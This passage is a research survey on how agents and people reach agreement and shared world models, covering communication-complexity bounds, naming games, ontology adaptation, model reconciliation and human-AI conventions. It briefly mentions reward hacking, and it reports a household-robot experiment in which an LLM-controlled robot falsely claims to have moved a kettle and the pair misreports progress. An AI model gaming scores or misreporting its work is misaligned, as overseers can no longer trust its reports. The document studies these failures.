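The term with D is the number of messages needed to reach a common prior. Each agent's information partition can split at most D − 1 times before every state has its own cell, so N agents can make at most N(D − 1) splits in total. If the agents sit in a ring, about N messages may pass between one split and the next, which gives about N²D messages for each task.

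For two agents and one task, the bound is of order D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε and δ both set to 0.1, the second term is 10,000. If the greenhouse has 50 yes/no variables, D is about 10¹⁵, so the second term hardly matters. Ignoring constant factors, the agents would need 36 years to reach the bound at a million messages a second, and each additional yes/no variable would double the time.

Nayebi also proves lower bounds, measured in bits instead of messages. In the table, ν is the distance between two agents' priors, equal to twice the prior distance defined earlier. Nayebi assumes here that ν is at most 1.

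| Protocols covered | Bits needed in the worst case, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| All protocols | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Those that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors were | MN²(ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Those that first establish a common prior, and in which no single bit changes the likelihoods by more than a fixed factor | MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)) |

Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages do much worse. They use a version of Aaronson's sampling trees, and the bound on their running time is exponential in D, so the exponent is enormous when D is 10¹⁵. If two agents already share a prior, the exponential term in D disappears, but Nayebi's formula still gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits when ε and δ are both 1/2.

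### Where do these costs come from?

The factor D seems to come from how the agents talk. Only the last lower bound in the table includes it, and that bound excludes plain statements of fact because they can change likelihoods by more than any fixed factor. For example, if Alice truthfully says "the heater is on", her message is certain in some states and impossible in others. Nayebi defends the restriction by arguing that real agents usually update gradually. But Alice needs only 50 bits to name one of 2⁵⁰ states. If she and Bob shared all their observations, and these determined the state, they would agree whatever their priors were.

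Different priors can make agreement impossible if the agents' observations don't determine the state. Nayebi's proof assumes that as long as agents disagree, some message will surprise one of them and split a cell. But suppose neither Alice nor Bob has any evidence, and they give wilting probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. Neither number rules out a state, so they can repeat them forever without agreeing. The upper bound therefore seems to also require that the agents have enough evidence between them to keep splitting cells.

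Some of the other large numbers come from loose bounds. Nayebi cites Aaronson's theorem for N agents with (δε)² in the denominator, but Aaronson's version has δε². Using Aaronson's version in the same argument reduces the accuracy term from M³N⁷/(ε²δ²) to M²N⁵/(ε²δ). For ten tasks and five agents, with ε and δ both 0.1, the term falls from about 780 billion to 310 million. Aaronson had also covered the case that gives the number with 19 trillion digits, and his bound for it has about 11,000 digits. Both numbers are far too large to be practical, but the gap between them shows that the exact figures mean little.

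Having many tasks and agents increases the communication needed even when the agents share a common prior. In the 2025 version, Nayebi proves the general lower bound for agents who share a uniform prior. The factor M depends on the choice of tasks, however. If ten questions about the greenhouse all depend mainly on the temperature, Alice and Bob can nearly settle them all by agreeing on the temperature. The factor N² is harder to interpret. By Aaronson's theorem, if agents with a common prior communicate through a central hub, the number of messages needed for each pair to agree grows only in proportion to N. The N² may therefore reflect a requirement that everyone agree at once, or a network without a hub.

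Nayebi interprets the bounds as showing that nobody can efficiently encode "all human values" in an AI system. But the agents in his model can all evaluate the same scoring functions and disagree only about which state they are in, so the bounds don't cover disagreements about how to score a state.

Rare states need separate treatment because disagreements about them can take many samples to find. Nayebi proves that any protocol based on sampling trees may need about 1/ν samples to find a difference of size ν between two priors. If the difference is as small as e^(−D), the number of samples is exponential in D. Such an improbable state barely affects an expected score, so agents who only want (ε, δ)-agreement could usually ignore it unless it were a disaster. Nayebi connects this result to *reward hacking*, in which an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. Testing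 on limited samples will miss some of the states where this happens.

All these bounds also assume that the agents already share a set of states. If their ontologies differ, building a shared set can also take a lot of computation. Checking whether one ontology is a conservative extension of another can take doubly exponential time, and testing whether marginals come from a single joint distribution is NP-complete.

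Nayebi advises avoiding the cases that need the most communication and computation. In a June 2026 talk, he recommended choosing a small set of objectives for each setting, such as those that matter for a coding assistant, or starting from a few that are widely accepted. His main example is *corrigibility*, which means that an AI system accepts human correction without resisting or manipulating it. To reduce D, he suggests concentrating on the states that matter most for safety and testing those through repeated interaction. The 2026 paper adds that agents sometimes need to agree only on the best action, not the expected score. These suggestions make sense even if the bounds are loose, though someone still has to decide which states matter before the agents have a common model.

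### Communicating just enough for a decision

If Alice and Bob only want to decide whether to open the vents, they can look for the shortest conversation that leads to a good decision. Bedaywi and colleagues call the number of bits in that conversation the problem's *communication complexity*, CC. CC doesn't include the computation needed to find the conversation, which can be enormous. Even if one bit from Alice is enough, there are exponentially many ways to choose which of her possible observations make her send 0 and which make her send 1.

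Their method shrinks the problem before searching. Each action has a table of payoffs, with a row for each of Alice's possible observations and a column for each of Bob's. The algorithm picks a limited number of sets of rows and sets of columns, and replaces each payoff with the average over all cells that belong to the same sets. It chooses the sets so that the probability-weighted total payoff in any block of rows and columns changes by at most a small error. Any conversation narrows the possibilities to such a block, so a short conversation earns almost the same expected payoff with the averaged table as with the original. Alice and Bob then tell each other only which sets their observations fall into.

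If the best short conversation has a value of α, this method achieves at least α − η with a number of bits of order

2^CC × min(m, 2^CC)/η²,

where m is the number of possible actions. The exponential dependence on CC is probably unavoidable. Unless P = NP, an efficient protocol that always leads to perfect decisions needs roughly 2^CC bits in the worst case.

Exchanging opinions about the best action can do much worse. In the earlier cases where Alice and Bob immediately agree on a poor action, their decision is worth only 2^(−CC/2) out of a maximum of 1, which is less than a thousandth when the problem needs more than twenty bits of communication.

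An early agreement may also break down if the conversation continues. The researchers therefore define *lasting agreement* as a point after which the agreed action never changes. It guarantees a value of at least 2^(−CC/2), so lasting agreement can't be worse than in the examples above. But reaching it can take a number of rounds proportional to n, the number of possible observations, even when CC is a small constant. With 2⁵⁰ possible observations, it could take about 10¹⁵ rounds, even though Alice could send her whole observation in 50 bits.

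The new protocol's advantage is clearest when observations are very long but a few bits are enough for a good decision. It also covers cases that satisfy the rectangle-substitutes condition, which, like the weak-learning condition, keeps communication complexity bounded however many observations are possible. The guarantee is less useful at realistic sizes. With a communication complexity of three bits, two actions and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 bits, ignoring constants. Alice and Bob would do better to send everything unless their observations were longer than that. The running time is also polynomial in n rather than in the length of an observation. If each observation consists of 50 yes/no readings, even writing down the payoff tables is infeasible.

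## Do agents build a shared model by talking to each other?

The last three sections mostly assumed that Alice and Bob can already name the event they are discussing. But agents may have to develop their terms while they talk. Researchers have studied this with image-recognition programs, simulated hunters and household robots. Even when such agents end up saying or doing the same things, their models may still differ.

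### The naming game

*Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models* (Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues, 2022) describes a game in which two agents develop shared names for what they see. Unlike agents in most earlier games of this kind, they don't find out after each turn whether they understood each other, because children seldom get such feedback when they learn words. The game instead assumes *joint attention*, which means both agents know they are looking at the same object, though perhaps from different sides.

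In the greenhouse, a round would go as follows:

1. Alice and Bob look at the same plant, and each forms an internal representation of it that the other can't see.
2. Alice works out how probable each name is given her representation, and draws one at random using these probabilities.
3. Bob already has a name for the plant. He compares how well the two names fit his own representation, z, and accepts Alice's with probability

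   r = min(1, P_B(z | Alice's name) / P_B(z | Bob's current name)).

Otherwise he keeps his own.
4. After they have gone through all the plants, Bob updates his model of what things with each name look like.
5. They swap roles.

Bob therefore always accepts a name that fits what he sees at least as well as his current one. If a name fits half as well, he accepts it half the time. He uses only his own model to decide.

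### Why the names reflect what both agents saw

Suppose there are two names, "tomato" and "pepper", equally likely before anyone looks. The first two rows of the table give the probability of each agent's representation under each name.

| | Tomato | Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's representation, given the name | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Bob's representation, given the name | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Probability of the name for Alice alone | 0.75 | 0.25 |
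| Probability of the name for Bob alone | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Probability of the name given both representations | 0.6 | 0.4 |

If Bob currently says "pepper", Alice proposes "tomato" with probability 0.75 and he accepts with probability 0.5, so he switches in 37.5% of rounds. If he currently says "tomato", she proposes "pepper" with probability 0.25 and he always accepts, so he switches in 25% of rounds. In the long run, switches in the two directions balance, which happens when he says "tomato" 60% of the time. This is the probability in the last row, although Bob never learned Alice's numbers. If he had ignored what he saw himself and accepted every proposal, he would have said "tomato" 75% of the time.

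The game is a version of the *Metropolis–Hastings algorithm*, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. The algorithm proposes random changes and accepts each with a probability chosen so that, in the long run, every state comes up as often as it should. Here the distribution is

P(w | z_A, z_B) ∝ P(w) × P_A(z_A | w) × P_B(z_B | w),

where w is the name and z_A and z_B are the two representations. Alice proposes names in proportion to P(w) × P_A(z_A | w), so her proposals already take care of the first two factors. Bob's acceptance rule supplies the third. Taniguchi and colleagues prove that the whole game, including the learning step, samples from the posterior of one joint model given everything both agents have observed. Alternating roles isn't necessary for this, as the example shows.

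Neither agent holds this joint model, which is a common extension of their two models. It has the same form as the model that joined Alice's heater and Bob's plants through the temperature, but the shared variable is now the name, so it assumes that the agents' views are independent given the name. The game therefore wouldn't help with the parity of two coins, because the coins are independent and have no correlation for a name to explain.

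The proof treats the name as a single variable, but in the published algorithm each agent keeps its own current name, and the two names can differ after a rejection. The theorem therefore seems to describe the game only approximately while the agents are still learning.

### Naming digits and fruit

Taniguchi and colleagues tested the game on 10,000 handwritten digits, which one agent saw upright and the other rotated by 45 degrees. They also used 2,350 photographs of ten kinds of fruit and vegetables, rotated by 25 degrees for the second agent. Each agent had a neural network that learned to compress and reconstruct images, and a model that sorted the compressed images into ten named groups. Nobody told the agents the correct categories.

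The table compares the game with three alternatives. Category scores are 1 for a perfect match with the true categories and about 0 for a random grouping. Name agreement is 1 if the agents always use the same name and about 0 if their names match only by chance.

| | Digits: category scores | Digits: name agreement | Fruit: category scores | Fruit: name agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 0.65 and 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64 and 0.65 | −0.08 |
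| Listener always accepts | 0.68 and 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52 and 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Naming game | 0.78 and 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76 and 0.77 | 0.92 |
| One program sees both representations | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The naming game did about as well as a single program with access to both agents' representations, as the theorem predicts. Agents who always accepted each other's names reached fairly high agreement on the digits, but their categories were no better than those of agents who never communicated, and on the fruit they were worse. Agreement on names is therefore poor evidence that agents have learned anything from each other, and much weaker evidence than an improvement in their categories.

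The agents came to share a way of sorting images into ten groups, which is a common abstraction in the sense of the first section. Their internal models did not have to become the same. Each agent could turn a name back into a picture of the right digit using its own network, trained on its own view. Taniguchi and colleagues fixed the number of names in advance and gave both agents the same kind of network, so the agents began with more in common than Alice and Bob might.

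*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game* (Inukai, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any number of agents and shows that it still approximates the posterior given all their observations.

### Do people accept names in this way?

In *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game* (Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2023), ten pairs of people played a similar game with coloured circles. The partners sat in separate rooms, and each first sorted 15 circles into categories labelled A to E. They then took turns proposing a letter as the name of a circle, and the listener pressed a button to accept or reject it. Each person made 45 of these decisions for each set of circles. The researchers used the participants' own categories to calculate how likely each listener should have been to accept.

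Listeners tended to accept more often when the calculated probability was higher, and the Metropolis–Hastings rule predicted their decisions better than four simpler rules, such as accepting with a constant probability. Okumura and colleagues conclude that people follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule "to some extent".

This is some support for the acceptance rule, but the experiment didn't test whether people pool different observations, because both members of a pair saw the same images. *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI* (2025) describes a deliberately minimal version of the game between a person and an AI agent, with the possible concepts fixed in advance. The paper also mentions a related game in which vision-language models, which handle both images and text, combine their knowledge by proposing captions to each other.

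### Is a language model a collective world model?

According to the theory of *predictive coding*, the brain forms representations by trying to predict sensory input. Taniguchi and colleagues suggest that societies do something similar through language, a hypothesis they call *collective predictive coding*. Each person perceives part of the world, proposes words and accepts or rejects other people's, and the resulting language represents the world better than any one person could.

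*Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) applies the idea to large language models. If language encodes what a society has jointly inferred about the world, a network trained to predict words could learn that collective model from text alone. *Beyond Individuals* (Taniguchi, 2025) presents this possibility as hypothetical.

The naming game theorem doesn't establish this. It covers agents who look at the same object and accept names by a particular rule, whereas people mostly write about things their readers can't see. People may also adopt a word because an important person uses it. *Generative Emergent Communication* calls it an open question whether real human communication performs this kind of inference.

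Even if it does, the text might not contain the whole joint model. Someone who had only the list of names from the greenhouse would know which plants Alice and Bob grouped together, but not what either of them saw. Ordinary sentences contain far more information than the list because they also describe how things look and what causes what. How much of a society's knowledge can be recovered from them is an empirical question.

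### Agents that correct each other's ontologies

When Alice and Bob negotiated over explicit ontologies, they looked for correspondences and mostly kept their own classes unchanged. In *Knowledge Improvement and Diversity under Interaction-Driven Adaptation of Learned Ontologies* (Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat, 2021), agents can instead change their classes whenever they disagree about what to do.

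In the main example, agents decide whether to hunt, collect or leave the things they encounter. Each agent learns rules from a few examples labelled with the correct decisions, and the program converts these rules into an ontology. One agent learns to leave anything that can't move or has sharp nails, and to hunt everything else. Another learns to hunt anything with eyes. They agree about rocks, but the first would leave a lion and the second would hunt it.

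To resolve the disagreement, they compare how many correct decisions each made in its latest task. The agent with the lower score gives way. If this is the second agent, it asks how the first agent defines the class that includes lions, and learns that its members "can move and has sharp nails". It then splits its own class of things with eyes. It now leaves alone those that can move and have sharp nails, and hunts the rest.

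Bourahla and colleagues ran 5,400 simulations of 40,000 interactions each, with 2 to 40 agents. By the end, the agents almost always agreed. Their average accuracy rose from 0.56 to 0.79, and the gain depended heavily on the number of agents. Pairs improved only from 0.57 to 0.61, while groups of 40 improved from 0.56 to 0.94.

Larger groups do better because a correct piece of knowledge is more likely to survive in some agent's ontology. Suppose two agents each make one mistake, about different objects. If the task includes only the object that the second agent has wrong, the first agent gets the higher score. If they then discuss the object that the first agent has wrong, the second will defer to the higher scorer and give up a correct decision. With only two agents, no other agent can correct the error. Average accuracy fell in 3.5% of all runs, and three quarters of these involved just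 two agents.

In 91% of runs, the agents didn't end up with the same ontology. On average, about 53% of the classes in the larger of two ontologies had an exact counterpart in the other, up from about 40% at the start.

An example adapted from Bourahla and colleagues shows how agents can always make the same decision while using different classes. Suppose Alice and Bob both water a plant exactly when its soil is dry, it isn't dormant and the sprinkler isn't due. Alice first checks whether the plant is dormant, and Bob first checks whether the soil is dry. They both leave a dormant plant in wet soil unwatered, Alice because it is dormant and Bob because the soil is wet. Their ontologies share only two classes, the class of everything and the class of plants that need water.

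So the agents could communicate successfully without their ontologies becoming the same, but they relied on shared basic terms. All the agents could recognise the same properties and knew the same possible decisions, so Alice could define any of Bob's classes in her own terms. The experiment did not test what would happen if one agent lacked a property.

Later experiments varied how agents learn and who gives way. Bourahla, Atencia and Euzenat (2022) found in *Knowledge Transmission and Improvement Across Generations do Not Need Strong Selection* that knowledge can improve from one generation of agents to the next even if the most successful agents aren't the teachers. *Value-sensitive knowledge evolution*, a master's thesis, considers groups that use other criteria to decide who gives way. Accuracy improved only when the criteria included past success. Favouring rare knowledge made the ontologies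 more diverse, and favouring independence sometimes led to faster agreement, but both greatly reduced accuracy.

A report from Inria, the French research institute for computing, describes agents with limited memory and several tasks that could either specialise and become accurate or learn to agree with each other, but apparently not both. Diverse ontologies might help a group recover when its environment changes, but according to the report there is no definitive evidence of this yet.

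### Two robots in a house

Language models can discuss anything they can put into words, which should make it easier for them to align their world models. Planning for two agents who each see part of the world is much harder in the worst case than planning for a single agent who sees everything the two see between them, but in theory a good enough communication channel can remove the difference. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026), in *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, tested whether dialogue helps agents align their world models in a simulated house.

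A language model controlled each of two robots, one four-legged and one humanoid. They started in different rooms, and neither could see the other's map of the house. Both could move objects, but only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch things on. A typical task was to put two toys next to each other and then move both to a shelf. The simulator carried out every physical action reliably, so failures came from planning and coordination.

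In one version, sending a message used up a turn in which the robot could have acted. In the other, a robot could send a message with any action without using an extra turn. The instructions also varied, either telling the robots to write only when necessary or encouraging them to write more. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Conflict* is the share of joint decisions in which both robots chose the same action on the same object.

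| | Tasks completed | Conflict | Messages per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Messages cost a turn | 53% | 1.5% | 3.8 |
| Messages cost a turn, encouraged | 47% | 0% | 4.2 |
| Free messages | 41% | 22% | 13.4 |
| Free messages, encouraged | 39% | 1.4% | 19.2 |

Talking almost eliminated duplicated work, but the robots completed fewer tasks. The same happened with two other models when sending a message used up a turn. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, task completion fell by 37 percentage points and conflict by 60; with Mistral Large, completion fell by 5 points and conflict by 41. Duplicating work may even have helped the silent robots, since one could succeed where the other failed.

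The exact percentages need some caution. If the comparison covers 80 tasks, as Dongre and Hakkani-Tür say, each success rate should be a multiple of 1.25%. The published rates aren't, but all five would fit a sample of 51.

### What the robots saw and what they believed

To test whether the robots' models converged, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür recorded two sets for each robot. The *observed* set contains the rooms, furniture and objects the robot has seen. The *believed* set also includes anything the other robot has mentioned. They measured the overlap between two sets by dividing the number of items in both by the number in at least one.

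Suppose the first robot has seen a table, a lamp and a cup, and the second has seen the table and a book. Their observed sets have an overlap of 1/4. If the first robot mentions the cup, the overlap of their believed sets rises to 2/4. If it then mentions a kettle that neither has seen, only the second robot adds the kettle to its believed set, and the overlap falls to 2/5.

The silent robots' observed sets had an overlap of 0.92 by the end, because both had explored most of the house. When sending a message used up a turn, the overlap fell to 0.67, and the overlap of the believed sets was only 0.51. About 66% of the things the robots mentioned were things neither had seen, and only 12% were things the sender had seen and the receiver hadn't. If we exclude mentions of things neither had seen, the overlap of the believed sets rises to about 0.86, which is higher than the 0.67 the talking robots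 reached from exploring alone but lower than the silent robots' 0.92.

Part of the drop in the believed sets comes from their definition. A robot that mentions a kettle presumably believes in it too, but the kettle is added only to the receiver's set. Some of the things that neither robot has seen are real objects that the task mentions and nobody has found yet. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür blame references to unseen things for the lower success rate. That is plausible, but they didn't test a version that prevented the robots from making these references.

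When the robots could message freely, the content of their messages got worse. They repeated nearly identical status reports. They also mentioned things the other robot had already seen, and did so more often than we would expect from their own observations.

Two episodes show a good and a bad conversation. In the first, one robot placed a toy pineapple on a particular kitchen counter and told the other exactly where to put the second toy. They completed the whole task, while robots that couldn't exchange messages completed a third of it. In the second, the robots had to collect a kettle, a lamp and a backpack. At the first step, one falsely said that it had moved the kettle. The other had just looked for the kettle without finding it, but replied that this part was complete. When the first robot later admitted that it didn't know where the kettle was, the second corrected it. They agreed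 to skip the lamp and the backpack, and finished by reporting that they were putting the kettle on a chair. They had completed none of the task, while silent robots completed 83% of it.

The three models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones, which may make fewer such mistakes. Language models can also do better when the information they need is already in text, as in the earlier experiments on consensus among AI agents. In the house, a statement about a kettle is useful only if it refers to an actual kettle. The second robot accepted the claim despite having evidence against it. Like the listeners in the naming game who accepted every name, it reached agreement by disregarding what it had seen for itself.

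## How can a person and an AI system plan from a common model?

A plan can be the best one in an AI system's model and still look wrong to the person who has to approve it. The Fetch robot, for example, has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Someone who doesn't know this will think the robot is wasting time by folding up before every trip. If she steers the robot herself, she may skip that step and tip it over.

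The robot could avoid the problem by following the plan she expects, but here that plan is dangerous. The robot can instead try to correct her model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) calls this *model reconciliation* and treats an explanation as a set of changes to the person's model.

### Two planning models

A planning model in this work has three parts:

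- facts that can be true or false, such as "the arm is tucked"
- actions, each with a cost, *preconditions* that must be true before it can happen, and effects on the facts
- a starting state and a goal.

A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to the goal. It is *optimal* if no other plan has a lower cost. Let M_R be the robot's model and M_H the person's version of it. The robot's plan π is optimal in M_R, but it needs explaining if M_H contains a lower-cost plan.

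An explanation corrects M_H on one or more points, each time bringing it into line with M_R. It is *complete* if π is optimal in the corrected model M̂, or in symbols

C(π, M̂) = C*(M̂),

where C is the cost of a plan and C* is the cost of the cheapest one. A *minimally complete explanation* is a complete explanation with as few corrections as possible.

In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, the robot has to carry a block to another place. It plans to pick up the block, tuck its arm, move and put the block down. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso, and a separate action, crouching, lowers only the torso. The person doesn't know that moving requires a tucked arm, that it requires a lowered torso, or that tucking lowers the torso. The search starts from her model and tries sets of corrections, smallest first. If every action costs 1, it finds the following:

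| Correction | Cheapest plan in her corrected model | Does the robot's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking seems unnecessary |
| Moving requires a tucked arm | Pick up, tuck, move, put down | Yes |
| Moving requires a lowered torso | Pick up, crouch, move, put down | No, the robot seems unable to move |
| Tucking lowers the torso | Pick up, move, put down | No, tucking seems unnecessary |

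So one corrected precondition is enough. Her model still differs from the robot's in two ways, but neither affects her judgement of this plan.

Corrections left out of an explanation could undo it later. If the person later learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but not that tucking lowers it, she will expect the robot to both tuck and crouch, and its plan will seem to fail. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if no further correction can undo it. Here the shortest monotonic explanations have two corrections, for example that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking lowers it.

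### What the search requires

The search has to find an optimal plan for each corrected model, and the number of possible corrected models doubles with every difference. Chakraborti and colleagues save time by first trying corrections that involve actions in the robot's plan or the plan the person expects. On four block-stacking problems, their search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three ways, and between 48 seconds and nearly two hours when they differed in ten. In a separate test with ten differences, the explanations needed only two or three corrections, but in a logistics domain with five differences, they needed four or five.

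Sometimes no algorithm can run this test. A greenhouse has a heater that is on or off and a temperature that varies continuously, which makes it a *hybrid system*. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) points out that optimal planning for these systems is undecidable, and questions whether explanations need optimal plans.

The search also needs M_H. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has M_H in the same format as its own model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this assumption unrealistic, because people can't easily write down everything they believe. Its method instead uses a language model to predict the differences between the two models from the person's question and the robot's own data.

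The robot may also be the one that lacks information. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework in which the person can interrupt the robot, and the robot asks for clarification when the person does something it didn't predict. A language model then identifies which of them is missing which fact. The process ends when each can predict the other's actions closely enough. The paper proposes an experiment about hosting a dinner party but doesn't report results.

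### Do people explain plans in this way?

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on a simulated search-and-rescue mission. In the first, 22 people played a robot with an accurate map and explained 12 routes by marking corrections on a teammate's outdated map. The twelve people who had no instructions to be brief mostly marked every difference between the maps. The other ten were told to use as little information as possible, and most of their explanations were minimally complete. In both groups, more people thought the corrections were necessary than thought they were sufficient.

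In the second experiment, 27 people with the outdated map judged whether the robot's routes were optimal. Most of those who asked for corrections judged correctly. The robot sometimes chose a route that already looked best on the outdated map. These routes needed no corrections but had an average cost of 16. The robot's own best routes had a cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections, and a compromise had a cost of 8.5 and needed one. People asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their map, probably because finding the best route is hard even with the right map.

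Several explanations may tie for the shortest, so length alone may not determine which one to give someone. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value some of these explanations more than others, even when they are equivalent in theory.

### When the person lacks the system's terms

A correction helps Alice only if she understands it. If the system's model is a neural network, she may have no word for the difference between its model and hers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) therefore have the system explain its plans in the person's own terms.

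Alice first lists the concepts she thinks are relevant. For each one, the system trains a *classifier*, a program that detects whether the concept applies to a given state. The classifier learns from examples where the concept applies and examples where it doesn't. Alice can then suggest an alternative plan, which the system tests in its own model.

Suppose the system plans to close the vents and then turn on the heater, and Alice asks why it doesn't turn on the heater straight away. In the system's model, turning it on straight away fails. Three of her concepts are false at that moment: "vents closed", "daytime" and "soil wet". The system samples similar states in which turning on the heater works. One of them is at night, which rules out "daytime", and another has dry soil, which rules out "soil wet". If the vents are closed in every sample, the system answers that the heater needs closed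 vents. If the samples rule out all three concepts, it reports that her vocabulary can't explain the failure, so she learns that she is missing a term.

When the alternative works but costs more, the system looks for concepts that explain the cost. In a modified version of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, one explanation was that attacking costs at least 500 when there is a skull to the left. Since classifiers make mistakes, the system assigns a probability to each possible explanation and can withhold any whose probability is below a threshold.

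Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge* and on variants of Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The classifiers were more than 99% accurate, and the search found the right explanation every time. In 19 of 20 responses, people preferred hearing which precondition was missing to hearing only which action had failed.

The explanations also helped people play. In one version of Sokoban, players had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. The 23 people who received concept-based explanations after a mistake finished in 44 seconds on average. The 25 who instead saw a picture highlighting the areas an AI agent would focus on took 134 seconds. However, the participants were all graduate students and only had to discover one simple rule.

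A person's concepts may be harder to find in more capable systems. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a neural network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50–65% accuracy.

### Teaching people a system's concepts

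If Alice's concepts can't express what the system has learned, she could try to learn the system's concepts. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The figures below come from the paper's final version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

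To find a concept, the researchers compared the moves AlphaZero planned with alternatives it judged to be worse. They looked for a direction in the network's internal representation that separated the two, using as few units as possible. This produced many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

- *Teachability.* They trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that exemplified the concept, and checked whether it improved on new ones. This removed 97.6% of the candidates.
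- *Novelty.* They checked whether they could reconstruct the concept more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the remaining concepts. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions of the concepts. The table shows how often they chose AlphaZero's move.

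| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

These results suggest that people can learn some of a system's concepts from examples alone, even when nobody has words for them. But the study tested only four grandmasters and had no comparison group that studied other material between the two sets of puzzles. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for stranger moves, but consider this less likely because such players already search for unusual ideas all the time.

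Most people also have less help than the grandmasters did. The grandmasters already shared the board, the rules and the goal with AlphaZero, and could check an idea by analysing the position. Alice may share much less with a system that runs her greenhouse.

### One ontology for everyone

Designers can avoid both translation and teaching by making everyone use the same ontology from the start. *Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) proposes this for organisations such as companies and hospitals. People and AI agents work with one explicit model, which records the current facts, the permitted actions and the causal regularities that a learning program has found. Each agent's own model is part of this shared model.

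Mantsivoda and Gavrilina think this is appropriate only under six conditions. It must be possible to state explicitly what exists, and the basic concepts must change slowly. Explicit rules must govern actions, and agents must be able to record and share the state of the world. New kinds of things must stay within known bounds, and deliberation must be harder than perception. Accounting meets these conditions, but driving on open roads and exploring unknown places don't.

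*Semantic Fusion* (Zaichyk, 2026) also uses one global ontology, but without a central store of facts. Each agent can access a slice of the ontology and keeps its own copy of the facts in that slice. When an agent proposes a change, a program checks it against the ontology's rules. Only agents whose slices include the changed items receive the update. Zaichyk proves that each agent's view behaves like the corresponding part of the global model, so checks on individual agents can establish that the whole system is safe. A simulated search-and-rescue mission with 250 agents processed more than 11,000 such updates.

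In both proposals, the shared model is a common extension by design, because each agent's model is the shared model with some parts left out. Nobody has to match vocabularies or merge models afterwards. But the agents can share only what the ontology can express, a restriction that Zaichyk acknowledges. An ontology written by chess experts, for example, would probably have had no terms for the ideas the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero.

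The checks also don't establish that an update is true. In the earlier experiment with two household robots, one falsely reported that it had moved a kettle. That report would pass any check that tests only whether a robot can move a kettle.

### Can people and language models build common ground?

People often create shared terms as they work together. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people can also do this with GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. One partner described an abstract figure made of simple shapes, and the other picked it out from a grid of ten. They swapped roles after each turn and saw every figure five times. The first experiment included 109 people, who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI.

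| | Correct in first round | Correct in last round | Words per message at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 6 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 56 |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | about 30 |

Pairs of people soon settled on short comparisons, such as "the ice skater", to describe the figures. GPT-5 gave long geometric descriptions, and two copies of it communicated almost perfectly. Pairs made up of a person and GPT-5 also improved, but they still did much worse than both other groups by the end. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its previous description if that description had worked than if it had failed.

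In a second experiment with 142 people, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use comparisons and shorten its messages over time. Mixed pairs then wrote messages as short as those of human pairs. They were slightly more accurate than before, but still much less accurate than human pairs. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners also need similar ways of interpreting what they see. This would explain why human pairs and AI pairs both did well.

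Training that rewards both success and short messages may help. Jones and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vaduguru and colleagues in which vision-language models trained this way developed conventions with human listeners. GPT-5 had no such training and ran at low reasoning effort, so newer models might also do better. The game tests only whether partners can identify the same thing, which is one part of planning together.

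### How much does a joint plan need?

Alice and the system often need to agree only on the effects of the actions they are considering. Alice can see that a plan will work if she knows the starting state and the preconditions and effects of the plan's actions. She also needs to know why the alternatives fail or are worse if she is to see that the plan is the *best* one. If she has only two alternatives in mind, an explanation can cover just those two.

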